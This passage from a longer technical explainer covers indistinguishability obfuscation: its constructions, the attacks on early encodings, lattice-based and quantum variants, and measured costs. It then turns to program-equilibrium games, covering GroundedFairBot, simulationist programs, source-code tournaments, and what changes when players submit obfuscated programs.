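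For deeper programs, the obfuscator publishes two encryptions of the program under different keys, using a scheme that allows computation on encrypted data. The user runs both encrypted copies on her input. She gives the two encrypted results, with a proof that she computed them correctly, to a small obfuscated circuit that checks the proof and decrypts one of them. The circuit contains only one of the two decryption keys, but it gives the same answers with either, so iO hides which key it contains. The security proof can then swap in an equivalent program one copy at a time, always replacing the copy whose key is not in the circuit.

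### How attackers broke the encodings

The security of all this depends on the encodings, which nobody could prove secure. The main proposals, published between 2013 and 2015, hide each number with a little random noise. To test for zero, the user computes a number that is small if the hidden value is zero and large otherwise. The arithmetic is modulo a huge number, but a small result has not wrapped around the modulus, so an attacker can treat each successful test as an exact equation between the secret quantities. With enough equations, she can solve for the secrets.

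Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues broke one of the encoding schemes this way in 2015, but their attack needed encodings of zero that obfuscated programs don't usually contain. A year later, Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry attacked obfuscated programs directly. They wrote two simple programs with identical behaviour. By applying a polynomial to the numbers from the zero tests, they could tell which of the two had been obfuscated, something iO is supposed to prevent.

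Later proposals used new assumptions made up for the purpose, and attackers broke several of those too. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, call the effort to understand these assumptions "tortuous".

### Proofs in idealised models

Some of the broken obfuscators had come with proofs of VBB security, which is stronger than iO. In 2014, two groups, one including Boaz Barak, proved that matrix-based obfuscators achieve VBB security for every circuit in an idealised model. In this model, everyone, including the obfuscated program, sends requests to an outside service that carries out the permitted operations and reveals only whether a result is zero, so nobody sees an actual encoding.

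The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because a reader can't break a call to an outside service into gates. It doesn't apply to Barak and colleagues' imagined device for the same reason. The theorem also implies that no real encoding scheme can replace the service for every program, because the result would be an obfuscator that the theorem rules out.

A proof in the model does rule out any attack that uses only the permitted operations, so an attacker has to exploit something specific to the real encodings. Miles and colleagues exploited the number that a real zero test returns, where the idealised service would return only yes or no.

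### From functional encryption to iO

The route that succeeded starts from functional encryption. With ordinary encryption, someone who has the key can read the whole message. In functional encryption, each key belongs to a function *f*, and applying it to an encryption of *x* reveals *f*(*x*) and nothing else about *x*. Two pairs of researchers, Prabhanjan Ananth with Abhishek Jain and Nir Bitansky with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, showed in 2015 how to turn this into an obfuscator. For a circuit C with 128 input bits, the obfuscated program consists of one encryption and 129 keys:

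1. The encryption contains the description of C and an empty string.
2. Each of the first 128 keys turns an encryption of C and a string into two new encryptions, in which the string has an extra 0 or an extra 1. The user keeps the one that matches the next bit of her input.
3. After 128 steps she has an encryption of C and her whole input. The last key reveals the output of C on that input.

Each key has to carry out the encryption for the next step twice. If encrypting took at least as long as computing the next key's function, each function would be at least twice the size of the one after it, and the first would need more than 2¹²⁸ gates. The scheme therefore has to be compact, meaning that encryption takes much less time than computing the function. If encrypting for a function with *m* gates takes 1,000√*m* steps and the last function has a trillion gates, the one before it needs about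 2 billion, the one before that about 89 million, and the sizes settle near 4 million. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) point out in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0* that without compactness, functional encryption with a single key is equivalent to ordinary public-key encryption.

The security proof compares two circuits with identical behaviour, working back from the last step, where both give the same output, to the first. Each step back can double the bound on an attacker's advantage, so over 128 steps the bound can grow by a factor of 2¹²⁸. It is therefore not enough for the attacker's advantage against each encryption to be negligible, because the bound could still exceed 1.

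The proof therefore needs sub-exponential hardness. This means that, for some constant *c* > 0, an attacker who takes about 2^(*k*^*c*) steps against a key of length *k* has an advantage of at most 1/2^(*k*^*c*). If *c* is ½ and the keys have 40,000 bits, the advantage is at most 1/2²⁰⁰, and multiplying it by 2¹²⁸ gives at most 1/2⁷².

### The construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai

The remaining task was to build compact functional encryption from assumptions that people already trusted. Jain and colleagues did this in 2020 with four assumptions, all of which have to hold with sub-exponential hardness:

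- The symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH) assumption concerns two groups linked by a bilinear map, an operation that combines *g*ˣ from one group with *h*ʸ from the other into an encoding of *xy*. It holds that the ordinary Diffie–Hellman assumption is true in each group.
- The learning-with-errors (LWE) assumption, about linear equations with small errors, also underlies the compute-and-compare obfuscators.
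- The learning-parity-with-noise (LPN) assumption over large fields holds that linear equations look random even if only a small fraction of them have errors, provided that those errors can be of any size.
- The last assumption is that some generator stretches *n* random bits into a polynomially longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the input bits.

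In the published version of their paper, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) used the Decision Linear (DLIN) assumption instead of SXDH. DLIN also concerns groups with bilinear maps.

A bilinear map can multiply two hidden numbers, but nobody can multiply the result again. Earlier work had shown that such a map, together with the other assumptions, would be enough to build indistinguishability obfuscation if there were a generator whose output could be computed without multiplying more than two private seed numbers together. The seed could also have a public part. Ordinary generators of the kind assumed above multiply at least five seed bits together.

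Jain and colleagues use LPN to get round this. Let σ be the seed of an ordinary generator. They publish *b* = *s*A + *e* + σ, where A is a public random matrix, *s* is a short secret vector and *e* is an error vector that is mostly zeros. By the LPN assumption, *b* looks random and hides σ. Wherever *e* is zero, anyone who knew *s* could recover σ by subtraction. If *s* were a single number, for example, the product of three seed bits would be

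σ₁σ₂σ₃ = (*b*₁ − *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ − *a*₂*s*)(*b*₃ − *a*₃*s*).

Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms in *s*, *s*² and *s*³, and everything else in the sum is public. If the private part of the seed already stores *s*, *s*² and *s*³, the calculation never multiplies private numbers together. In the real construction, *s* has many entries, and the private part stores all the products of those entries that could occur. The private part is still shorter than the generator's output because *s* is short.

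Some outputs are wrong because they depend on a position where *e* is not zero. Storing a correction for every output would make the seed as long as the output, and marking the wrong outputs openly would reveal where the errors are. The construction instead arranges the corrections in square blocks and stores each block as two smaller matrices. For example, a 100 × 100 block with only three nonzero corrections is the product of a 100 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 100 matrix, which together contain 600 numbers instead of 10,000. Each correction is then a sum of products of two private numbers, which the bilinear map can compute. The calculation is the same for every output, so it doesn't reveal which ones were wrong.

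The assumptions have been studied for a long time, but none has been proved, and the construction needs all of them to hold. LPN goes back to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s, and the best known attacks for the settings used here take sub-exponential time. The construction also involves a long chain of transformations. Jain and colleagues list six in their 2022 paper, including one that strengthens weak security. They report that several published methods for that step misapplied a lemma, although the one they use avoids the mistake.

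The 2022 paper drops LWE. The 2020 construction needed it partly to make encryption fast enough, because preparing the corrections for one input took as long as the computation itself. The newer method prepares the corrections for many inputs together, so the time per input falls below the size of the computation. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) also replaces the separate assumption about the generator with sparse LPN, in which each equation contains only a few unknowns.

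### Obfuscation that a quantum computer could not break

All of these versions rely on bilinear maps. A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute *x* from *g*ˣ, revealing the numbers that the groups are supposed to hide. Someone who keeps a copy of an obfuscated program can attack it once such a computer exists.

Nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on LWE, so cryptographers have tried to build iO from it and related problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In most of these proposals, the obfuscator publishes an encrypted program together with hints that let the user decrypt its outputs. The security proof then has to assume that LWE remains hard for someone who has the hints.

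These assumptions have a poor record. In 2021, Samuel Hopkins, Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin found counterexamples to two of them by choosing particular circuits for which the hints reveal too much. The obfuscators remained unbroken but lost their security proofs. Evasive LWE, roughly the assumption that a certain kind of hint is useful only for the calculation it was designed for, has had similar problems. Researchers have used it to obfuscate programs that reject every input, and have since found kinds of hint for which it is false.

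*Lattice-Based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo, 2025) bases its obfuscator on NTRU, a lattice problem from the 1990s, and a new variant of LWE. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) already uses that obfuscator as a component in encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Yao-Ching Hsieh, Jain and Lin proposed another lattice-based obfuscator in 2025, with hints designed to avoid the earlier attacks. Each obfuscator depends on an assumption that is only about a year old.

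*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, August 2026) shows, under a new assumption about quantum proofs, that a certain kind of security proof can't base quantum iO, which obfuscates programs that run on quantum computers, on any falsifiable assumption. This holds even for programs that reject every input. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can tell whether an attacker has broken it, as with LWE and one-way functions. The result rules out proofs that turn an attacker on the obfuscator into an attacker on the assumption and query the first attacker only in restricted ways. It doesn't cover obfuscators whose output is a quantum state.

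The obstacle doesn't extend to ordinary programs, since Jain and colleagues built iO for them from falsifiable assumptions. Barhoush and colleagues say that researchers have found neither a construction from standard assumptions nor a similar obstacle for ordinary programs that must withstand quantum attackers.

A more recent paper, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026), proposes a different route to quantum iO. It adapts an idea by Ran Canetti and colleagues, who obfuscate an ordinary circuit by repeatedly replacing small parts with ones that do the same thing. The paper sets out the properties a quantum version would need but does not provide one.

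### Programs that read inputs of any length

A program in a program game must be able to read opponents at least as large as itself to cooperate with its own copy. An obfuscated circuit can't do this, because its input length is fixed and obfuscation makes the circuit larger than its input. The alternative is to obfuscate Turing machines. These are the standard mathematical model of programs with loops, and they accept inputs of any length.

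Venkata Koppula, Allison Lewko and Brent Waters showed how to do this in 2015, assuming iO for circuits, one-way functions and generators that never give two seeds the same output. Their obfuscated program contains a small circuit that runs the machine one step at a time. The user stores the machine's memory in encrypted form, and the circuit checks it against a short fingerprint so that she can't alter it between steps. The obfuscated program's size doesn't depend on how long the machine runs or how much memory it uses.

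The obfuscated program does grow with the maximum input length L, which the obfuscator has to set in advance. If the security proof loses a factor of two for every input bit, as above, the keys have to withstand attacks of more than 2ᴸ steps. An attacker can try every *k*-bit key in 2ᵏ steps, so *k* has to be greater than L. The obfuscated program then contains a key longer than the longest opponent it can read, so in a program game two copies of an obfuscated HandshakeBot couldn't read each other.

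In *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (2025), Jain, Jin and colleagues describe an informal "input-size barrier". A security proof seems to need enough time to check that two programs behave identically, which can mean trying every input. They consider iO for all programs, with no limit on input size, a major open problem.

In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin found a partial solution. Their obfuscator has no input limit, but it guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs look alike only if their equivalence can be proved in PV, a formal system for reasoning about efficient algorithms. The security proof can then follow the short proof of equivalence line by line instead of going through the inputs. The obfuscator needs sub-exponentially secure iO for circuits and one-way functions, as well as a slightly strengthened LWE assumption.

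This covers the seller who wants to hide how her lowest price divides into cost and margin, since one line of arithmetic proves that two such programs have the same threshold. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some equivalent programs have no such proof, and many arguments that use iO depend on pairs like these. When Waters and Sahai hide an encryption key, for example, one step requires that a random string not be an output of a pseudorandom generator, and there is generally no known short proof of that for a particular string.

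Abhishek Jain and colleagues extend the method to programs that are mostly public. If a player's program contains ten megabytes of public code and a kilobyte of secret settings, the size of the protected part can grow with the secret settings alone. They also show that the guarantee would extend to all equivalent programs if someone could build either of two simpler tools without an input limit. One is witness encryption, which Bitansky and colleagues used to build their locked box, and the other is a kind of short proof that is the same whichever solution the prover knows. A lattice-based candidate for such witness encryption exists, but its security proof uses evasive LWE.

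### Measured costs

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation (IO/iO)*, a page of online notes, cites a 2017 measurement for a program that outputs 1 if all 32 of its input bits are 1. The plain circuit has 31 gates, and the obfuscated program took up nearly a dozen gigabytes. A table of the program's answers to all 2³² inputs would take about half a gigabyte, and publishing that table would satisfy the iO definition perfectly.

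In another 2017 implementation, Shai Halevi and colleagues obfuscated programs with 80-bit inputs and just over 100 states. They had to leave out the scaling factors that stop a reader from changing an input bit partway through a run, so their obfuscator works only for programs that read each bit once. They didn't expect implementations of the schemes available then to handle much larger programs.

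Nobody appears to have fully implemented the construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai. It nests one layer of encryption for every input bit, and its running time is a large polynomial. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed it as an amazing theoretical result but called the proofs "kind of ugly".

Theoretical results on the size of obfuscated programs are more encouraging. The best general constructions for circuits and Turing machines make a program about twice as large, plus a fixed overhead. That overhead matters less as the program grows, but it accounts for most of the size when the program is as small as those people have obfuscated so far. In *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, Shi, Ma and Dai pursue obfuscation whose resource use grows only slightly faster than the program's size, again for programs with proofs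 of equivalence.

*Diamond iO*, a lattice-based design that Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi published in 2025, is meant to be practical. It replaces the nested encryption with matrix multiplications for each input bit, which removes one of the most computationally demanding parts of the usual route from functional encryption to iO. But its security proof relies on evasive LWE, a new assumption called all-product LWE, and an idealised model of a random-looking function.

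## Cooperation by running the opponent's program

An obfuscator must preserve a program's behaviour, so a player can always run an opponent's program, even if she can't understand its code. Some forms of cooperation require little more than being able to run it.

### A first move for programs that copy each other

Two programs that run each other and copy the result never finish, because each waits for the other. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot (GroundedFairBot for short) avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and copying its opponent the rest of the time. He compares it to tit for tat. The chain of runs resembles a repeated game in reverse. The last program to start cooperates, as a tit-for-tat player does in the first round, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran.

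If two players, Ann and Bob, both submit GroundedFairBot, the chance that the chain is still growing after *k* programs is (1 − ε)ᵏ. This shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. At ε = 1%, the chain grows beyond 1,000 programs only about once in 23,000 games. Both players cooperate however long the chain gets.

Now suppose Bob switches to a program that defects against GroundedFairBot with probability *q*. Ann's program doesn't see the move that Bob's program will make in the game. It sees the result of a separate run, which also defects with probability *q*. Ann's program therefore defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs used earlier, Bob pays 1 when he cooperates and receives 3 when Ann does, so he gets

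−(1 − *q*) + 3[1 − (1 − ε)*q*] = 2 + *q*[1 − 3(1 − ε)].

He would have got 2 by cooperating, so defecting changes his payoff by *q*[1 − 3(1 − ε)], which is zero or negative when ε is at most 2/3. For these values of ε, two copies of GroundedFairBot are a program equilibrium. The equilibrium also holds if the players choose different values of ε, as long as neither exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero.

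A larger ε shortens the chain but makes defection less costly:

| ε | Average number of programs in the chain | Bob's payoff if he always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 |

GroundedFairBot is easy to write. The Python version in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* has three lines after its headers, although the post lists potentially long running times among the program's weaknesses.

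### Playing against other kinds of program

GroundedFairBot responds only to what its opponent does, so it can also cooperate with programs that work differently. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC, a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will.

The proof uses Löb's theorem again. If there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove that GroundedFairBot cooperates if there is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates. DUPOC finds this proof and cooperates, so GroundedFairBot cooperates too.

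CliqueBot defects against GroundedFairBot because their source code differs. GroundedFairBot copies that defection except when it cooperates without first running CliqueBot, so the two programs gain almost nothing from reading each other's code.

GroundedFairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. A proof-based program called PrudentBot is designed to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would probably defect against a program that always defects. GroundedFairBot defects against such a program with probability 1 − ε, so it passes this test if PrudentBot requires a probability of at most 1 − ε.

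### The trouble with a third player

The obvious extension to three players is for each program to run both opponents unless it cooperates outright, which it does with probability ε. At ε = 1%, a program starts 1.98 others on average, those start about 3.9 more, and the numbers keep growing.

Let *h* be the chance that a program finishes. It finishes if it moves outright or if both of the programs it runs finish, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below ½, *h* is the smaller solution, because the chance of finishing within a given number of levels starts at ε and never exceeds ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 1%, the programs finish in about one game out of 99.

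Cooper and colleagues show that running just one opponent, chosen at random, is enough to sustain cooperation in some games. In their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1, including herself, and each defector keeps 2. A program can run one opponent and copy its move. If a player defects, the others' defections hurt her no matter who defected first, and cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3.

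This fails when players have to punish the right person. In another of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8. Player 1 can't defect, but she can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. A defector gains 5 by keeping the 8. The defector loses 3 if the other one defects in return and another 3 if player 1 takes money from her, so it takes both penalties to outweigh the gain.

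If player 1's program runs player 2's and the result is defection, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3. Player 1 would have to run both of their programs to find out, and then the programs might never finish.

### Sharing random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program set the depth of its chain in advance. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program's time step is the number of entries before the first one below ε. Each program then runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence.

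For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the sequence begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the program is at step 2. It proceeds as follows:

1. Delete two numbers, so that the sequence starts with 0.04, and run all three programs on the rest. They find themselves at step 0 and make their opening moves.
2. Delete only one number, so that the sequence starts with 0.35, and run all three programs again. They are at step 1, so each looks at the opening moves before it chooses.
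3. Choose a move based on the six moves seen so far.

A program at step 2 never runs another program at step 2 or above, so the process always ends. A program at step 1 receives only the shortened sequence, so it cannot determine whether it is making the real move or a later program is running it. It is in the same position as a player in a repeated game that might end after any round.

The programs finish with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite if at least two of them use an ε below ½, because the number of runs at least doubles with each step. At step 100, a program would start more than 10³⁰ runs. Nearly all of these runs are repeats, so if the programs store their results, three programs at step 100 need at most 300 different runs.

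Cooper and colleagues use these programs to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. The players agree on a sequence of moves that gives the desired payoffs on average, and each program follows it as long as everyone else has. The others punish the first player to depart from it. When ε is small enough, this sustains any average payoffs the players can reach, as long as each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff.

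Tennenholtz's theorem, which relies on comparing text, also covers payoffs exactly equal to the minimax. But it assumes that the players randomise independently, whereas players with shared random numbers can also coordinate. For example, two players who want to meet but disagree about where could use a shared random number to choose between the two places.

The players might be able to create the shared numbers themselves. Each puts a random string of *k* bits in her program, and the programs XOR all the strings and use the result to generate a long sequence. As long as one player chooses her string at random, nobody else can influence the combined string. But a generator started from *k* bits can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a highest possible step. A program that could detect it was at that step could defect without being caught, because no other program would be running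 it. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when *k* is large, but leave the details for future work.

### Watching for private random numbers

Each program in this construction also has private random numbers, so two programs could get different results from running the same opponent. If Ann's program runs Carol's, it has to supply private numbers for the run, and Bob's program would supply different ones. Carol's program might then cooperate in Ann's run and defect in Bob's, and only Bob would think that Carol deserved punishment.

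Cooper and colleagues therefore have the programs run each other under supervision. If a program reads its private numbers during a run, the program that started it receives a special symbol instead of a move. All the programs then see the same history, treat the symbol as a breach of the agreement, and punish it.

They would prefer to check whether the private numbers affect the move, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide that for every program. The supervisor instead checks whether the program reads the memory that holds the numbers, so a program that reads a private number triggers the symbol even if the number doesn't affect its move.

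This check requires more than black-box access, because the supervisor has to watch the program's memory as it runs.

### Programs that use opponents only by running them

If the programs don't share random numbers, each can still compute its step from its own random sequence and control the sequences of the programs it runs. But the programs in the real game may then be at different steps, so one may detect a defection that another misses.

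This doesn't matter when a player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's move. In the game where player 1 can move money between players 2 and 3, a player who defects with probability *q* gains 5*q*. The others notice independently, each with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), and their punishments reduce her payoff by at least 6*q*(1 − ε) on average. She therefore loses by defecting if ε is below 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games of this kind.

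For other games, they ask what any program could achieve if it used its opponents' code only by running it. They call such programs simulationist. A simulationist program may run its opponents on any random numbers, but only against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs.

The definition restricts the pairings because a program could otherwise learn about an opponent's text indirectly. For example, Ann's program could run Bob's GroundedFairBot against a program that cooperates only if the code it receives starts with the letter "a". GroundedFairBot usually copies its opponent's move, so Ann's program could usually infer from that move whether GroundedFairBot's code starts with "a".

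Simulationist programs can do more than the programs built on time steps. In a trust game, for example, player 1 has 3 units of money, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends the money, it doubles, and player 2 can keep all 6 or return 4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return 4.

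If player 2's program were greedy with probability *q*, it would pass both runs with probability (1 − *q*)². Player 2 would then average (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than the 2 he gets by always being fair. With only one run, he would average ¾ × 3 = 2.25 at *q* = ¼, so he would do better by sometimes being greedy.

### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates to show that simulationist programs can't match text comparison in general. The pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

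- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third does.
- If exactly one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, she gets 9 and the others get 10.
- In every other case at least one pirate defects. Defectors get 14 each and the rest get nothing, but if all three defect, pirate 3 gets nothing.

The pirates can sustain equal sharing if their programs compare text. Each submits the same program, which cooperates if all three texts match and hires a lawyer if they don't. If one pirate submits anything else, the other two hire lawyers, and she gets 9 instead of 10.

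Equal sharing also works with shared random numbers if ε is at most 1/5. The other two programs then receive the same history, so if it contains a defection, they both hire a lawyer.

Without shared random numbers, one pirate may hire a lawyer against a defector while another still cooperates, and a single lawyer is useless. Suppose the programs use time steps, and pirate 1 uses one random number to defect with probability ¾. She picks a number that comes after the ones the other programs delete, so she makes the same choice in every run that a given program carries out. Each of the other two programs then detects her defection with probability at most ¾, independently of the other.

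If the others punish by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, an average of 13. Her expected payoff is therefore at least 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75. If the others punish by defecting, she still gets 14 whenever she defects, because the first two defectors take all the gold that's left. That gives her at least 10.66 on average. Mixing the two punishments doesn't help the others, so she does better than the 10 she would get by sharing.

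The same problem affects all simulationist programs that have no shared random numbers. A program may run others that run others in turn, and its depth in a particular game is the length of the longest such chain. Pirate 1 can submit a program that behaves like the agreed one at depths below some number *t* and defects at depth *t* or more. A rival's program needs a depth of at least *t* + 1 to detect this, because every program it runs has a smaller depth than its own.

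Cooper and colleagues derive a contradiction from this:

1. Let *t* be the largest number for which pirate 1's program has depth *t* or more with probability at least ¾. Pirate 1 defects at those depths.
2. Defecting in return doesn't deter her, because she gets 14 with probability at least ¾, an average of at least 10.5. The others therefore have to hire lawyers.
3. Let *p* be the probability that she defects and *d* the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, she gets 10 + 4*p*(1 − *d*) − *d* on average. This is no more than 10 only if *d* is at least 4*p*/(4*p* + 1), which is at least ¾.
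4. So pirate 2's program has depth *t* + 1 or more with probability at least ¾. If pirate 2 defects at those depths, the same calculation requires pirate 1's program to have depth *t* + 2 or more with probability at least ¾.
5. But *t* was the largest number with that property, so equal sharing isn't an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that if one player replaces her program with another that finishes on every input where the old one did, all the programs will still finish. Without this condition, a program could run forever whenever it detected a defection. Cooper and colleagues leave payoffs undefined in that case and don't count it as a deviation, so a player could rule out an opponent's defection by submitting such a program.

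### What is still unknown

Cooper and colleagues don't know exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain without shared random numbers. Their theorem gives a condition that every equilibrium of such programs must meet, but meeting it may not be enough. In two-player games, the condition doesn't exclude any outcome that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs and satisfies a strong form of efficiency. It is an open question whether simulationist programs can reach all these outcomes without shared random numbers.

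They sketch a program that might close part of the gap. It would run each opponent several times at low steps and only once at high ones, and check whether a surprising move was a defection or a punishment for another player's defection. They conjecture that programs of this kind can sustain more outcomes, but haven't proved it.

The players may also need different distributions of steps. In one example, a government can choose democracy or dictatorship, and 99 citizens can each pay or evade taxes. Democracy with honest taxpayers is impossible if every player's chance of stopping is the same at each step, as it is in GroundedFairBot. The condition doesn't rule it out if the chance can vary.

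### What people submitted to tournaments

Online tournaments offer some evidence of how people use a rival's code. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran one on the discussion forum LessWrong, where entrants wrote programs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and each program received its rival's source code.

The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, includes a sample program that runs its rival against one particular program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the rival does. Two copies of the sample program cooperate, and they always finish because each runs the other only against that always-cooperating program. But a rival can exploit the sample program by cooperating with that one program and defecting against everything else.

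According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored the opponent's source code and moved at random. The winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Running such a program once reveals little, because its move in the real game may be different.

Oesterheld told Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that many programs in the tournament checked whether the rival's code contained a particular word, and that he thought the winner contained such words but defected anyway. His account doesn't match the published results, although text checks do seem to have been common. One entrant reported that most of his program's mutual defections, apart from those caused by randomness, were against programs that reacted to how his code was written or whose tests of its behaviour were confused.

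The result is weak evidence about whether cooperative equilibria are stable. Entrants wrote their programs separately, the published version of GroundedFairBot came five years later, and some commenters complained that a prize for the highest score turned the game into a contest. A player who only wants to beat the others has a reason to lower their scores, unlike a player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

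Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, later held a contest for programs of up to 240 characters. Under the rules in *which 240 character program wins*, each entry must be a line of JavaScript that receives its rival's code and sets a variable to 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. One submission counted how often the digits 1 and 0 appear in that code.

Filan, who took part, said many entrants cooperated if the rival's program contained code that on its own would mean cooperation. The rest of that program could still override the decision. Running the rival's program was also risky, because the rules disqualified programs that ran for too long. Filan thought simple text checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't write something cleverer in so little space. Each person could submit three programs and bet on the result, and he realised afterwards that the best plan was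 to submit two that helped the third win, then bet on the third.

Time limits also affect what a program can learn by running its rival. In a debate about contest rules, one LessWrong user considered what would happen if programs could call their rivals but not read or change them. Under such rules, a program has to wait for its rival's answer and may run out of time, because it can't edit the rival's code to remove deliberate delays before running it.

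In another LessWrong tournament, which had several rounds, the programs could run each other. One entry that tied for first place used the time limit to test whether a rival ran its opponents. It ran the rival against a program that never answers. If the rival replied in time, it evidently wasn't running its opponents, and the entry looked a few moves ahead to find the most profitable way to play against it. If the rival timed out, the entry played tit for tat. Only three rivals turned out not to run their opponents, and the entry's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

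## What changes when a player submits obfuscated code

Obfuscating a cooperative program can leave a player worse off. Obfuscation preserves the program's behaviour, but in a program game the opponent's program reads the text, so rewriting the text can change the opponent's move. Obfuscation can also make a program respond wrongly to its own copies.

Published work on program equilibrium does not appear to analyse obfuscated submissions. Conclusions below without a named source are inferences from the definitions, not published theorems. They assume an ideal obfuscator that has the VBB property and can protect programs with inputs of any length. No real obfuscator can do this for every program, so this is the most favourable case for a player who wants to hide her code. Using iO instead does not change whether programs that compare texts or run each other cooperate, because both kinds of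 obfuscation preserve behaviour, but it does affect programs that search for proofs.

### Programs that refer to their own text

Howard's CliqueBot contains its own text in quotation marks. If Ann obfuscates it, the result behaves like the original, so it still cooperates only with the text of the plain CliqueBot. Suppose Bob submits the plain version. Ann's program finds that Bob's text matches the plain CliqueBot and cooperates, while Bob's program finds that Ann's text differs from its own and defects. Ann gets −1 and Bob gets 3. If both players submit the same obfuscated file, each copy compares that file with the plain text, finds a difference and defects.

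The same mistake removes DUPOC's protection against exploitation. DUPOC searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with a particular text, which is supposed to be its own, but after obfuscation it still searches for a proof about the old text. If Ann submits an obfuscated copy of DUPOC and Bob submits the plain version, Ann's program can prove that Bob's cooperates with plain DUPOC, so it cooperates. But Bob's program receives the obfuscated text. If it can't find a proof that this text cooperates with it, it defects and Ann gets −1, even though neither program has proved anything false.

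A program doesn't need to reproduce its own code if it has direct access to the text its player submitted, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* assumes. Otherwise it does, and obfuscation makes this harder. The program would have to contain its original text, the obfuscator and the obfuscator's random choices, and then repeat the obfuscation to find out what its player submitted. VBB and iO guarantee nothing in that case, because both definitions assume that the random choices are independent of the program.

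### One file or two

An obfuscated CliqueBot with direct access to the submitted text cooperates with an identical file. But the obfuscator makes random choices, so two players who obfuscate the same program separately will almost certainly end up with different files, and both programs will then defect.

An efficient obfuscator can't avoid this by producing the same text every time. Suppose an indistinguishability obfuscator often turned some program P into the same text twice. Someone could then use it to find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1:

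1. Write a program P′ that behaves like P, except that it gives the opposite output wherever C outputs 1. Pad P to the same size.
2. Obfuscate both programs many times and look for matching texts.
3. If there is a match, C never outputs 1. If there is none, C almost certainly outputs 1 somewhere.

If C never outputs 1, P and P′ behave identically, so by the iO property their obfuscated texts match about as often as two obfuscations of P do. If C outputs 1 on some input, the programs behave differently and their texts never match. Comparing the texts would therefore solve circuit satisfiability efficiently, which most researchers think is impossible.

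The players therefore have to share one file in advance, and it matters who makes it. Suppose Ann makes the file and sends it to Bob. If both submit it, each copy receives the same input. As long as the copies use no random numbers and can't tell which player they are acting for, they make the same move, so nothing Ann hid in the file can favour her when both submit it. But she could have hidden an instruction to cooperate with a different program that only she has, and Bob can't rely on finding that instruction by reading the file. If she submits that program and it defects, she gets 3 and Bob gets −1.

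Bob can protect himself by insisting that the comparison stay in plain text. The file would then begin with a readable rule that runs the obfuscated part only if the opponent's text is identical to the file's own. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's copy defects without running that part.

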